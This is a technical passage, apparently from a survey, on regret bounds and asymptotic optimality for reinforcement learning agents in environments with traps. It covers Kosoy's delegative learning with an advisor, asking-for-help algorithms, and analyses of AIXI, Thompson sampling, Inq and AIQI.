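Kosoy asked the critic which assumption about the world would exclude X and Y, but the critic wanted to exclude neither. An agent could instead maximise expected reward under a good fixed prior, as AIXI does, without a guarantee of doing well in every environment of a broad class. The critic thought guarantees of eventual optimality suit bounded problems, but not decisions that steer a whole civilisation.

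Kosoy took seriously the proposal to ask only that an agent approach the best average performance under its prior. Regret bounds would then still help to guarantee that human knowledge and values are passed on to a machine, but they would no longer define intelligence. Kosoy had two reasons for not adopting the proposal, and the first was computational. For some learnable classes, feasible algorithms approach the best average performance. One is *posterior sampling*, in which the agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, and then draws again. Kosoy suspected, but had not proved, that no feasible algorithm does this outside learnable classes.

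The second reason was that a definition of intelligence should explain why intelligence works in this world. The critic thought this needed no explanation because evolution, which tries many priors and has plenty of simple ones available, could well have produced an animal whose prior happens to suit our world. Kosoy replied that if the prior fits the world only by coincidence, the definition has left out part of what intelligence is.

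Kosoy also warned of *Bayesian paranoia*, which can affect an agent with a simple prior. Suppose that an agent earns 0.5 per step with its left arm at its side. It believes that lifting the arm is equally likely to raise this to 0.9 for ever or to send it to Hell, where it earns nothing. Under this prior, lifting the arm is worth 0.45 per step on average, so the best choice is never to lift it, and the agent never learns what would happen. If lifting the arm is in fact harmless, the agent's regret is 0.4 per step for as long as it runs.

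The two-button proof shows why this dispute is hard to settle. A rule that forces agents to test what they fear lets the paranoid agent learn that its fear is unfounded, but it destroys other agents in environments where the fear is justified. The critic accepts that some agents will miss harmless opportunities forever, but Kosoy does not, and so needs an assumption that excludes environments where the fear is justified from the class.

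Under the same post, Kosoy used the argument from evolution to defend the idea that intelligence has a simple core. Kosoy argued that unrelated tricks for prehistoric problems would almost certainly not have got people to the Moon, but that trial and error had a fair chance of finding a simple general algorithm, if one exists. A commenter proposed a middle view, that intelligence consists of many innovations that each help a little with a fairly broad range of tasks, which would make a trip to the Moon less surprising and weaker evidence for a simple core. Kosoy found this view plausible, but thought that only a few of the innovations would matter for a coarse measure such as the growth rate of regret.

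The critic eventually conceded part of Kosoy's case, agreeing that we need to explain why some simple prior does well in our universe and that the theory of average performance does not explain it. But the critic still did not expect learning theory to produce an algorithm people would trust with big decisions, and thought it might at best help them choose a prior.

### Delegative reinforcement learning

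An agent that cannot safely test the buttons could ask someone who knows. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) lists this among the known ways around the two-button problem, though it is the least common. Most researchers instead assume that the agent can recover from every error. Others give it prior knowledge, such as a list of the catastrophic actions, or one fully safe policy with regular resets.

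In Kosoy's version, called *delegative reinforcement learning*, the agent can hand the decision to an advisor at any step. The advisor's action then affects the environment as if the agent had taken it, and the agent sees which action it was. The agent knows which states are rewarding, but not how actions change the state or how the advisor behaves. It starts with $N$ equally likely hypotheses, each describing both. There are finitely many states and actions.

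The central assumption is that the advisor is *sane* under every hypothesis. A sane advisor never takes an action that is a trap, and in every state it takes an action that is optimal in the long run with probability greater than some $\varepsilon$. Beyond these two conditions, it may act arbitrarily badly.

The agent uses posterior sampling with a check before each action. It draws a hypothesis and works out the best action under it. If there is some chance that the advisor would take this action under every hypothesis the agent has not yet discarded, the action can't be a trap, and the agent takes it. Otherwise, the agent delegates. After each step it updates its beliefs and discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold $\eta$. If it didn't discard these hypotheses, a remote possibility of danger would be enough to make it delegate.

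With two buttons, a single delegation is enough. Under hypothesis X the advisor presses A, and under hypothesis Y the advisor presses B. Suppose X is true but the agent draws Y. It plans to press B, notices that under X the advisor would never do so, and delegates. The advisor presses A, so the agent reaches Heaven and learns that Y is false.

The number of delegations stays small because each one is informative. The agent delegates when its hypotheses disagree about what the advisor might do, so watching the advisor reduces its uncertainty by at least order $\eta\varepsilon$. This uncertainty starts at $\ln N$, so the agent delegates at most about $\ln N/(\eta\varepsilon)$ times on average.

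The regret bound adds up four losses. If we keep only the discount factor, the threshold $\eta$ and the number of steps $m$ between draws, they are of order

$$\eta,\qquad \frac1m,\qquad \sqrt{\frac{(1-\gamma)\,m}{\eta}},\qquad \frac{(1-\gamma)\,m}{\eta^2}.$$

The first term is the risk of discarding the true hypothesis, the second is the reward lost by changing plans at every draw, the square root is the reward lost while following wrong hypotheses, and the last term comes from delegation. Setting $\eta=(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$ and $m=(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$ makes all four terms equal to $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$, the rate Kosoy proves for normalised regret under every hypothesis. The number of delegations grows like $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. With a horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ of 100 million steps, and ignoring constants, regret is about 0.01 and the agent delegates about 100 times.

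The constants in the bound are large. They include $N^{3/2}$, the number of actions, $1/\varepsilon$, and a quantity related to the bias span that measures how much harm an ordinary mistake can do. With 10 hypotheses, 4 actions, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and a value of 1 for this last quantity, the bound would fall below 0.1 only for horizons longer than about 645 billion steps, even if the theorem's unspecified constant were 1. The user also has to set $\eta$ and $m$ in advance for a particular discount factor.

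### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Delegative reinforcement learning needs a finite list of hypotheses and states, but a real agent rarely sees exactly the same situation twice. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces the list with a measure of similarity between situations. Its agent can ask a mentor to show what they would do in the current situation.

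Plaut and colleagues first considered safety alone. The payoff at each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe then, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these payoffs, which is its chance of getting through the whole run. Sublinear regret would be far too weak a requirement. A risk of one in 10,000 per step leaves only a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 steps. They therefore require the agent's total extra risk, compared with the mentor's, to go to zero as the planned run gets longer. The agent never observes the payoffs, since in life one sees whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

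To transfer advice between situations, they assume *local generalization*. If $\mu(x,a)$ is the payoff of action $a$ in situation $x$, and $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy, then for some constant $L$

$$\big|\mu(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu(x,\pi^m(x'))\big|\;\le\;L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert .$$

Advice given in one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. For example, what a doctor does about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray is probably also right for a 3.1 mm spot.

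Plaut and colleagues prove that this assumption is not enough. Without a further restriction on the mentor's policy, any agent that asks at a vanishing rate is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. To prove this, they divide the interval from 0 to 1 into many sections and choose the safe action in each one independently, so advice about one section gives no information about the others. With a million steps, 10,000 sections, $L=1$ and 1,000 questions, at least 90% of the sections contain no question, and the agent has to guess there. A wrong guess carries an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but the agent makes about 450,000 of them. Its chance of surviving them all is roughly 1 in 77,000, while the mentor is certain to survive.

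The mentor's policy must also belong to a known class that an agent could learn if no mistake were fatal. The agent then runs a standard learning algorithm, which keeps its disagreements with the mentor rare, and asks for help unless the mentor's answer in a similar earlier situation supports the action it is about to take. Because of local generalization, a supported action does little harm even when it is wrong.

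In 2025, Plaut and colleagues gave a version that needs fewer questions, although its bound on the extra risk falls somewhat more slowly. Ignoring constants and logarithms, if one number describes a situation, over 100 million steps the agent makes about 100 mistakes, each with a risk of at most 1 in 10,000, for a total extra risk of 0.01. It asks roughly a million questions, on 1% of the steps. The rates worsen quickly as situations take more numbers to describe. With $n$ numbers, both the total extra risk and the share of steps with a question fall only like $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$, so when $n$ is 10, lowering both to 0.01 takes about $10^{44}$ steps.

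The 2024 paper left open whether an agent could also earn high reward in an MDP with traps and no resets. In 2025, Plaut and colleagues showed that the same algorithm does so, under the same kinds of assumption and for infinitely many states. Because the agent never sees payoffs, its behaviour cannot depend on them, so its safety guarantee holds simultaneously for all payoff functions that satisfy local generalization. They show that a guarantee this broad also implies that the agent's reward stays close to the mentor's. Both regret and the number of questions are sublinear.

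### Whether the advisor only moves the problem

This approach handles the traps in the two-button problem only by relying on an advisor who knows where they are. If the advisor presses the buttons at random in both X and Y, its behaviour carries no information about which environment the agent is in, and every agent again has a regret of at least $T/2$ in one of them. The learnable class in Kosoy's theorem is a class of environments paired with advisors, and the sanity requirement excludes pairs like these.

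In the 2019 paper, Kosoy grants that nobody can overcome the problem of irreversible mistakes without prior knowledge, and presents the advisor as a way to pass that knowledge on. People have this knowledge for any task they can already do, but much of it is intuitive and hard to specify formally.

Kosoy's agent can do better than its advisor, who has to know which actions are safe but can be almost useless at choosing among them. For example, no action is a trap in a bandit with four arms, so an advisor who picks arms at random is sane for any $\varepsilon$ below 1/4. An agent that always delegated to this advisor would have linear regret, while Kosoy's agent learns to pull the best arm.

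The guarantee from Plaut and colleagues lacks this advantage because it measures regret against the mentor, so an agent that follows its mentor into Hell has no regret. They accept that the guarantee becomes trivial if the mentor is certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, and suggest that people should perhaps avoid high-stakes applications for which no reliably safe mentor exists.

A commenter under the 2018 post doubted that a sane advisor would exist once a capable AI had started to change the world. If the AI is partway through building a nuclear reactor and hands control to an advisor who does not understand reactors, the advisor's next action may be disastrous. Kosoy suggested a shared diary in which the advisor, and later the AI, would write down the reasons for each step. The advisor would never build a reactor without first reading an explanation of it, so an AI that takes only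 actions the advisor might take would not either. The commenter thought this amounted to requiring that people can understand the AI's reasoning, and Kosoy had no formal analysis of the proposal.

The advisor also makes this kind of bound harder to use as a definition of intelligence, because the bound measures how well an agent learns with the right advisor. Humanity as a whole has had no advisor to warn it of new dangers, yet it has survived so far.

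### A favourable world

Kosoy's explanation was that humanity happens to live in a favourable environment. A single person or a small group can hardly lead everyone into a trap, and large groups rarely try the same unusual policy at once. Human history would then resemble learning in episodes, with each life as one episode. Likewise, in billions of years of evolution no gene has destroyed all life on Earth, perhaps because that much destruction is hard to cause.

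Kosoy sketched a corresponding assumption that the world has layers, each safe to explore for an agent that has studied the earlier ones. A series of increasingly powerful learning algorithms, such as evolution, then humanity, then individual people, explores these layers in turn. The first algorithm rarely falls into traps. After it has run for a while, but not long enough to make a trap likely, the second can use its knowledge to explore further, again at little risk, and so on.

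The critic thought this overrated trial and error. People have avoided nuclear war through constant thought, and could not have learned to do so by trial and error. Most species that ever lived are extinct. Protecting the ozone layer from CFCs, gases once used in refrigerators, took scientific knowledge that nobody could have gathered in one lifetime. Kosoy replied that each generation can build on the knowledge of earlier ones, and that people acted on CFCs only after some of the damage was visible. CFCs are therefore a poor guide to dangers that people must handle correctly the first time. Kosoy also speculated that the favourable-world hypothesis does not bode well for surviving the risks of AI.

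They also disagreed about posterior sampling. An agent that gives a 5% probability to the hypothesis that nuclear war would be beneficial has a 5% chance of starting one each time it draws a hypothesis. Kosoy expected the agent to reject this hypothesis first, because it implies that the agent's initial peaceful policy is losing value quickly, which the agent could check. This would prevent a war only if the agent rejected the hypothesis before drawing it.

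Kosoy then tried to build the optimism into the prior by giving more weight to environments that an agent can learn to handle. The critic compared this to assuming that things end up lower than expected, instead of having a theory of gravity. In the critic's view, a real theory would explain which features of our world make traps avoidable, such as that physical laws are the same everywhere, that the effects of most local actions die away, and that small things often behave enough like large ones to serve as models of them. Kosoy agreed with much of this list and summarized part of it by saying that the world is effectively reversible for humanity as long as nobody disturbs it too much.

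Kosoy pointed out a weakness in using the favourable-world assumption to choose the class for a regret bound. Suppose the class contains every environment in which some simple starting policy rarely falls into a trap. Any learnable class fits this description if the starting policy is the learning algorithm itself, so the assumption rules something out only if the starting policy is restricted. Kosoy suggested limiting how much computation it may use, but the two buttons show that this is not enough. The policies "press A" and "press B" both need almost no computation, yet choosing "press A" puts X in the class and leaves Y out, and choosing "press B" does the opposite. Whoever picks the starting policy has therefore decided which button is safe, as the advisor did.

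The critic did not object to research on such classes of environments, but did not expect our world to belong to one. The critic also would not want anyone to conclude that an algorithm is safe to run in our world because it has a regret bound for such a class.

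## Guarantees in environments where mistakes can be undone

Without an advisor, a guarantee for a very broad class of environments must either leave out the losses caused by traps or exclude environments with traps. *Asymptotic optimality* leaves out these losses. It requires the agent's future value to converge to the best value still attainable from its current situation, so opportunities the agent has already lost do not count against it. If the environment lets the agent recover from its mistakes, asymptotic optimality leads to sublinear regret.

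### Weak, in-mean and strong optimality

Let $V_\mu^\pi(h_{<t})$ be the discounted value of policy $\pi$ from step $t$ onwards, after the history $h_{<t}$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let $V_\mu^*(h_{<t})$ be the best value any policy could still achieve after that history. The agent's shortfall at step $t$ is

$$\Delta_t=V_\mu^*(h_{<t})-V_\mu^\pi(h_{<t}).$$

The shortfall is random because it depends on the history, so it can converge to zero in several senses. An agent is asymptotically optimal in a class of environments if its shortfall converges to zero in every environment in the class.

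| Form | Requirement as $t\to\infty$ | Serious mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | $\Delta_t\to0$ with probability 1 | eventually stop |
| In mean | $\mathbb{E}[\Delta_t]\to0$ | may continue, but become ever less likely at any given step |
| Weak | $\frac1t\sum_{k\le t}\Delta_k\to0$ with probability 1 | may continue, but take up a vanishing share of the time |

Strong optimality implies weak optimality and optimality in mean, but neither of those implies the other. For example, if a bandit's arms give rewards of 0 and 1, an agent that pulls the worse arm at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on is weakly optimal. It is not optimal in mean, because its shortfall at each of those steps is certain to be at least $1-\gamma$.

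A second agent divides time into blocks, each twice as long as the one before. In the $n$th block, it pulls the worse arm throughout with probability $1/n$. The chance of a mistake at each step goes to zero over time, so this agent is optimal in mean. But it will almost certainly pull the worse arm in infinitely many blocks, and each of those blocks brings its average shortfall back to about one half, so it is not weakly optimal.

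### Why a ruined agent can qualify

An agent that presses the wrong one of the two buttons goes to Hell, where no action earns any reward. From the second step onwards, both its value and the best value it can still achieve are zero, so its shortfall is zero. It therefore meets even the strong requirement, although its regret is $T$.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011) introduced the weak and strong forms in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* and pointed out this defect. They thought it was probably unavoidable for learning in environments with traps. The defect also explains why an agent can be asymptotically optimal in all computable environments even though no agent can have sublinear regret in all of them.

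### Why AIXI falls short

Hutter conjectured that AIXI was weakly optimal in all computable environments. Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010 by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring. Leike gives a short version of the proof.

Suppose that in environment $\mu$ a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. A second action sends the agent on a detour that gives no reward and leads back to the start. The detour lasts for nearly the agent's whole effective horizon, and takes up a larger share of it the later the agent sets out. If AIXI took the detour infinitely often, its true value at the start of each detour would approach zero. A Bayesian agent learns to predict the results of its own behaviour, so AIXI's estimate of its value would approach zero too.

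But AIXI's estimate cannot fall that far. Nothing AIXI sees in $\mu$ contradicts $\mu$, so its belief in $\mu$ never drops below the initial weight $w(\mu)$. Since the safe action earns 0.5 per step in $\mu$, AIXI always expects at least $w(\mu)/2$ from its best policy. AIXI can therefore take the detour only finitely many times.

A second environment is identical to $\mu$ until AIXI has taken its last detour, after which the neglected action gives a reward of 1 at every step. AIXI never observes this change, so its shortfall stays at 0.5 for ever. Orseau named this the *good enough effect*, because the agent decides that its current strategy is good enough and that further exploration is not worthwhile. It affects every agent that maximises expected reward under a fixed prior over all computable environments.

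### Why exploration has to be random

Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy, even one that explores forever on a fixed schedule, is strongly optimal in all deterministic computable environments.

In the proof's first environment, the action "up" pays 0.5 and "down" pays 0. After some step $T$, a strongly optimal policy must never play "down" for an unbroken block of steps that carries a quarter of the discount weight, which is 29 steps when $\gamma=0.99$. The second environment is the same, except that playing "down" for such a block after step $T$ unlocks a reward of 1 for every later "down". The policy receives the same rewards in both environments, so it behaves the same way and never unlocks the higher reward. It gets at most 0.5 when at least 0.75 is available.

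A randomised policy can escape this argument because it need not reach a step after which it is certain never to play such a block. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, give the example of an agent that explores with probability $1/t$ at step $t$. It explores less and less often, but still infinitely many times.

Some kinds of agent cannot achieve even weak optimality. If a deterministic policy is computable, a computable environment can predict its next action and reward only the opposite one. Whether weak optimality is possible also depends on the discount function. With weights $\gamma_k=1/(k(k+1))$, half of the remaining weight at step $t$ lies in the next $t$ steps. To explore for most of its horizon, an agent must therefore explore for about as long as it has already run, which badly lowers its average performance. Lattimore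 and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy is weakly optimal under this discounting. For geometric discounting, they constructed a weakly optimal agent, but it is not computable.

### Thompson sampling

*Thompson sampling* is another name for posterior sampling. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, studied a version that works for any countable class containing the true environment. The agent repeats these steps:

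1. Draw an environment at random, according to the current posterior probabilities.
2. Follow the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon, which is long enough to cover all but a share $\varepsilon_t$ of the remaining discount weight. The share $\varepsilon_t$ shrinks towards zero over time.
3. Update the probabilities using everything observed along the way.

The agent keeps each draw for a whole horizon because a reward may take many steps to reach, and an agent that kept switching between draws might never reach it.

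Leike and colleagues proved that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean in every environment of the class, whatever the discount function. As Leike explains in his thesis, if the agent draws an environment that overestimates the reward, the actual rewards will be lower than predicted, which is evidence against that environment. An environment that underestimates the reward may remain plausible while the agent follows the policy that is optimal for it, since nothing the agent observes contradicts it. But the probability of the true environment never goes to zero, so the agent keeps drawing it, and the higher rewards that follow are evidence against the environments that underestimate the reward.

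This reasoning works for deterministic environments. In random ones, bad luck can look like evidence against a true hypothesis, so the proof for the general case takes another route. It starts from the fact that the agent's predictions about its own policy become accurate. That policy includes, with some minimum probability, the best policy for each environment that the agent is still likely to draw. The predictions must therefore become accurate for each of those policies too. Suppose the agent draws $\rho$ when the true environment is $\mu$, and let $\pi_\rho$ and $\pi_\mu$ be their best policies. Once the two environments agree on the value of each policy to within $3\beta$,

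$$V_\mu^*\;<\;V_\rho^{\pi_\mu}+3\beta\;\le\;V_\rho^*+3\beta\;<\;V_\mu^{\pi_\rho}+6\beta .$$

The best policy for the drawn environment is therefore within $6\beta$ of the best policy for the true one. For any $\beta > 0$, the probability that this bound fails goes to zero as the agent gains experience.

Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal, because the agent sometimes commits itself to a bad draw. Suppose a safe action pays 0.5 and, for every $k$, the class contains an environment in which taking the other action twice in a row opens a better path after step $k$. No finite amount of experience rules out all of these environments, so the agent tries the double move infinitely often. If no better path exists, it would do best to turn back after the first action, but it carries on with its plan. Its shortfall at that moment is at least $(\gamma-\gamma^2)/2$, or 0.045 when $\gamma=0.9$.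 (Cohen, Catt and Hutter describe Thompson sampling as weakly optimal, but Leike and colleagues left that question open.)

### Agents with strong guarantees

An agent can also explore by deliberately seeking information. Lattimore's agent BayesExp explores whenever the information it expects to gain exceeds a slowly falling threshold. It is weakly optimal in all computable environments, including random ones, if its horizon grows more slowly than time.

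Cohen and colleagues obtained the strong form with an agent called Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner. Most of the time Inq takes the action with the highest expected reward under its current beliefs. Occasionally it takes a step of an *expedition*, which is a plan chosen to reveal as much as possible about the environment. The information gained is the divergence between the agent's beliefs before and after,

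$$IG=\sum_\nu w(\nu\mid\text{after})\,\log\frac{w(\nu\mid\text{after})}{w(\nu\mid\text{before})} .$$

For each expedition of $m$ steps, Inq takes the next step with probability

$$\min\Big\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\ \eta\,\mathbb{E}[IG]\Big\},$$

where $\eta$ is a constant. The first term keeps the total probability of exploring from exceeding 1. The second makes exploration fade as there is less to learn. Inq's prior leaves only a finite amount of information to gain, so the probability of exploring goes to zero. But an expedition keeps some chance of happening for as long as it would teach the agent something. Inq therefore comes to predict the results of every course of action over any fixed number of steps, and can choose the best one.

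The theorem requires a bounded horizon, which means that there is a limit to how far-sighted the agent can become. Geometric discounting satisfies this condition.

Inq decides again at each step whether to continue an expedition, because committing to long expeditions in advance would make its value collapse repeatedly. For a ten-step expedition, the probability of continuing is at most 1 in 1,100 per step. Unless Inq's other choices happen to match the plan, the chance of completing a particular ten-step expedition is at most 1 in $2.6\times10^{30}$, but the proof only requires this chance to be above zero.

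In February 2026, Kim and Lee presented AIQI, an agent that has no model of its environment. For each available action, it predicts the discounted reward that will follow if it takes that action and then follows its usual policy. It takes the action with the highest predicted reward, except that with a small fixed probability $\tau$ it acts at random. For any tolerance $\varepsilon>0$, its settings can be chosen so that, with probability 1, its shortfall eventually stays at or below $\varepsilon$.

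This is slightly weaker than strong optimality, because the random actions never stop. For $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the agent in the theorem takes at most one random action in 10,000 steps on average and predicts rewards 917 steps ahead. In a bandit whose arms give rewards of 0 and 1, such an agent could lose 50 units of reward per million steps forever, so its regret would grow linearly.

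The main proof assumes geometric discounting, though Kim and Lee extend it to discount weights that fall faster. The proof also assumes a *grain of truth*. AIQI's predictor combines many hypotheses about future reward, and one of them must be correct. Since future reward depends on AIQI's own behaviour, that hypothesis has to describe AIQI as well as its environment.

### Recoverable environments

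To turn asymptotic optimality into a regret bound, Leike and colleagues need an assumption that excludes traps. They call an environment $\mu$ recoverable if

$$\sup_\pi\Big|\,\mathbb{E}_\mu^{\pi^*}\big[V_\mu^*(h_{<t})\big]-\mathbb{E}_\mu^{\pi}\big[V_\mu^*(h_{<t})\big]\Big|\;\to\;0\quad\text{as } t\to\infty .$$

The first term is the value still attainable at step $t$ if the agent has followed the optimal policy $\pi^*$ until then. The second is the value still attainable if it has followed $\pi$ instead. Because the condition covers every $\pi$, even an agent that has behaved as badly as possible until a late step $t$ must lose almost nothing from then on if it switches to the optimal policy.

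They prove that an agent has sublinear regret in $\mu$ if $\mu$ is recoverable, the agent is asymptotically optimal in mean there, and the discount function satisfies three conditions. The discount weights must always be positive and never increase, and the effective horizon must grow more slowly than time. Thompson sampling therefore has sublinear regret in every recoverable environment of its class.

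The proof compares the agent with the policy that earns the most over the first $m$ steps. Recoverability implies that the highest expected discounted reward attainable from any late step $t$ is nearly the same for both, whatever each did before. Asymptotic optimality implies that the agent's own expected discounted reward is close to this maximum. The comparator's expected discounted reward from step $t$ onwards can therefore exceed the agent's by only a small amount.

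It remains to get from discounted reward to the plain sum in the definition of regret. Let $d_k$ be the comparator's expected reward at step $k$ minus the agent's. If the discounted average of these differences from any step after $t_0$ onwards is below $\varepsilon$, then

$$\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}d_k\;\le\;\varepsilon+\frac{t_0}{m}+\frac{1+\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\cdot\frac{H_m(\varepsilon)}{m},$$

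where $H_m(\varepsilon)$ is the number of steps after $m$ that carry all but a share $\varepsilon$ of the remaining weight. The term $t_0/m$ covers the time before the agent has learned. The last covers the end of the period, where the agent may have been giving up reward before step $m$ for the sake of reward after it. Both of these terms vanish as $m$ grows, which leaves an average regret of at most $\varepsilon$. Since $\varepsilon$ can be as small as one likes, average regret goes to zero.

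The converse is false. The agent that pulled the worse arm at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on has regret that grows only logarithmically, but it is not optimal in mean.

### What the theorem permits with geometric discounting

Geometric discounting meets all three conditions that Leike's regret bounds place on discounting, since its weights are positive and decreasing and its horizon is constant. Kosoy's 2018 claim that the bounds rule it out is therefore not strictly correct, but geometric discounting does make recoverability very hard to satisfy.

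The robot with the sticky door shows why. Suppose it receives a reward of 1 per step in the charging room and nothing elsewhere, and can stay in the depot indefinitely. Getting from the depot to the charging room takes five steps on average. When $\gamma=0.99$, starting in the depot instead of the charging room lowers the robot's value by 4.8%. This loss is the same at step 100 as at step 100 million, so it never goes to zero. The environment is therefore not recoverable in the theorem's sense, even though the robot can undo every move.

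A growing horizon solves this problem. Leike and colleagues give the example weights $\gamma_t=e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$. The total weight from step $t$ onwards is then about $2e^{-\sqrt t}$, so losing five steps forfeits about $5/(2\sqrt t)$ of the value. This fraction is 0.025 at step 10,000 and 0.0025 at step one million. At step one million, 99% of the remaining weight lies in the next 9,200 steps or so, which is less than 1% of the steps already taken. If the horizon grows without limit, every finite MDP in which the agent can always get from any state to any other is recoverable.

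The restriction reflects a conflict between maximizing discounted reward and minimizing regret. Suppose the depot pays 0.9 per step, the charging room pays 1 and the corridor pays nothing. When $\gamma=0.9$, setting off for the charging room is worth only 0.62, so the optimal policy is to stay in the depot forever. This policy's undiscounted regret is about 0.1 per step. With the growing horizon, the trip becomes worthwhile after roughly 600 steps.

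With geometric discounting, the theorem still covers bandits, where a bad pull does not affect later choices, and environments where recovery keeps getting faster. It does not cover most MDPs, so Kosoy's remark is right about those.

Inq's guarantee of strong optimality needs a bounded horizon, but most MDPs are recoverable only if the horizon grows. Thompson sampling has a weaker guarantee but works with any discount function, so this theorem gives a regret bound for Thompson sampling in many environments where it gives none for Inq.

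### What Hutter proved about AIXI

AIXI's average regret does not go to zero in every computable environment, as the two-button example shows. The common claim that it does probably comes from a misreading of a theorem that Hutter published in 2002.

The theorem concerns histories that some policy $\pi$ generates in the true environment $\mu$. Suppose there are policies $\pi_1,\pi_2,\dots$ such that, on these histories, the value of $\pi_t$ from step $t$ onwards converges to the best attainable value in every environment of the class. Such policies are called *self-optimising*. Hutter proved that the Bayes-optimal agent for the class is then self-optimising too, in the sense that its value in $\mu$ converges to the best attainable value on the same histories.

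The proof rests on one inequality. Writing $\pi_\xi$ for the Bayes-optimal agent and $h$ for the history before step $t$,

$$w(\mu\mid h)\big(V_\mu^*(h)-V_\mu^{\pi_\xi}(h)\big)\;\le\;\sum_\nu w(\nu\mid h)\big(V_\nu^*(h)-V_\nu^{\pi_t}(h)\big).$$

The Bayes-optimal agent has the highest average value, so its average shortfall is no larger than that of $\pi_t$, which goes to zero by assumption. The true environment $\mu$ contributes $w(\mu\mid h)$ times the agent's shortfall in $\mu$, and this cannot exceed the agent's whole average shortfall. Since the weight $w(\mu\mid h)$ does not go to zero, the agent's shortfall in $\mu$ must go to zero.

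The theorem therefore depends on a condition about the history, which a policy other than AIXI may have produced. Leike blames much of the confusion on Hutter's original statement, which did not make clear where the histories come from. If a policy that explores enough runs first and AIXI takes over late enough, AIXI will act almost optimally, but it may never explore that much by itself. Switching from exploration to AIXI isn't a general solution, because the agent would have to know the true environment to tell when to switch.

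Hutter proved a guarantee for an agent that generates its own history. It applies to finite MDPs in which the agent can always reach every state, and it requires a growing horizon. In these MDPs, a policy can ignore the past and explore everything again in a fixed number of steps, which become a negligible share of the horizon as it grows. Self-optimising policies therefore exist for every history, including the agent's own. The agent in this result considers only MDPs of this kind, not all computable environments as AIXI does.

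AIQI is not self-optimising. It learns what reward followed each action, and if another policy produced the history, those rewards also depend on that policy's later choices. An action that leads to a good opportunity will look poor if that policy always wasted the opportunity.

### Asymptotic optimality as a measure of intelligence

Leike concluded that asymptotic optimality was the only criterion for general reinforcement learning that some but not all agents meet and that does not depend on a prior. But it is a poor measure of intelligence because it concerns only the limit. An agent could do nothing for a billion years before starting Thompson sampling and be just as asymptotically optimal as one that started at once. In a recoverable environment, the delayed agent's regret would still be sublinear.

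No finite record of behaviour could therefore show that an agent has the property or lacks it, and the property cannot rank two agents that both have it. The regret theorem has the same weakness. If $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$, and the agent has learned enough by step one million, its average regret over 100 million steps is at most about 0.02. But the theorem doesn't limit how long the agent may take to learn enough. Leike and colleagues think concrete rates are probably impossible for classes this large.

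Asymptotic optimality fits badly with discounting because it doesn't constrain performance in the early steps, which carry most of the weight. Kosoy therefore wants optimality in the limit as the discount factor approaches 1, rather than as time goes to infinity.

Over a finite lifetime, the agent with the guarantee may do much worse than one without it. Leike and colleagues describe a bandit in which the first arm is known to pay slightly less than 1, one of the other arms pays exactly 1, and the rest pay nothing. If the first arm pays 0.999 and there are 100 others, a Bayes-optimal agent with $\gamma=0.99$ always pulls the first arm and has a regret of 0.1 after 100 pulls. Thompson sampling tries about 50 worthless arms before it finds the best one, even if it draws a new hypothesis after every pull, so its regret is about 50. It overtakes the Bayes-optimal agent only after about 49,500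 pulls. Thompson sampling is still asymptotically optimal here, while the Bayes-optimal agent is not, because it continues to fall short by 0.001 on every pull.

### The danger of exploring for ever

Asymptotic optimality can require an agent to enter traps. Suppose a robot earns 0.5 per step and has never pulled a certain lever, which leads to Heaven in one environment and to Hell in another. The two environments look identical until the robot pulls the lever, so the probability that it never does is the same in both. If that probability were above zero, the robot's shortfall in the first environment would approach 0.5 with that probability, which violates all three forms of asymptotic optimality. An agent that is asymptotically optimal in both environments must therefore eventually pull the lever with probability 1, even if it leads to Hell.

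Leike draws the same conclusion for environments with traps in general, in a formulation that the philosopher Toby Ord suggested: either the agent gets caught in a trap or it is not asymptotically optimal. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) builds on this point to argue that asymptotically optimal agents eventually destroy or disable themselves in dangerous environments.

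AIQI takes random actions at a constant rate, so it will eventually take a fatal action even if it correctly predicts the result. With two actions, one of them fatal, and one random choice in 10,000 steps, this takes 20,000 steps on average. Inq explores less as it learns, but its exploration favors actions that would give it new information, such as pulling an untried lever that could be fatal.

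In this light, AIXI's tendency to eventually stop exploring looks less like a defect. An agent that stops exploring may miss a better outcome, but it may also avoid pulling the lever. Kosoy's critic had the same worry in 2018, and did not expect any asymptotically optimal agent to be both useful in our world and have a decent chance of avoiding very bad outcomes.

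## Facts that can only be guessed, such as passwords

The theorem on recoverable environments sets no limit on how long an agent may take to learn. Excluding traps does not guarantee fast learning, because some very simple environments contain a fact, such as a password, that an agent can find only by trying one possibility after another.

### The bound one would hope for

The regret bound for UCRL2 grows in proportion to the number of states. Kosoy points out in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that any sophisticated model of the world has an enormous number of states. Thirty objects, each in one of 10 conditions, already give $10^{30}$ states, though a short program may describe them all. We would therefore like a bound that depends on the environment's Kolmogorov complexity $K$ instead of the number of states.

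The environment here is an MDP in which the agent can always get from any state to any other. It comes with a *representation*, a rule for working out the current state from the history, and the agent starts out knowing neither. The hoped-for bound is

$$R_T\;\le\;C\,K^{\alpha}D^{\beta}T^{\delta},\qquad \delta<1,$$

apart from logarithmic factors, with the same constants $C$, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\delta$ for every environment. The diameter $D$ has to appear because an environment with a huge diameter is almost one with a trap.

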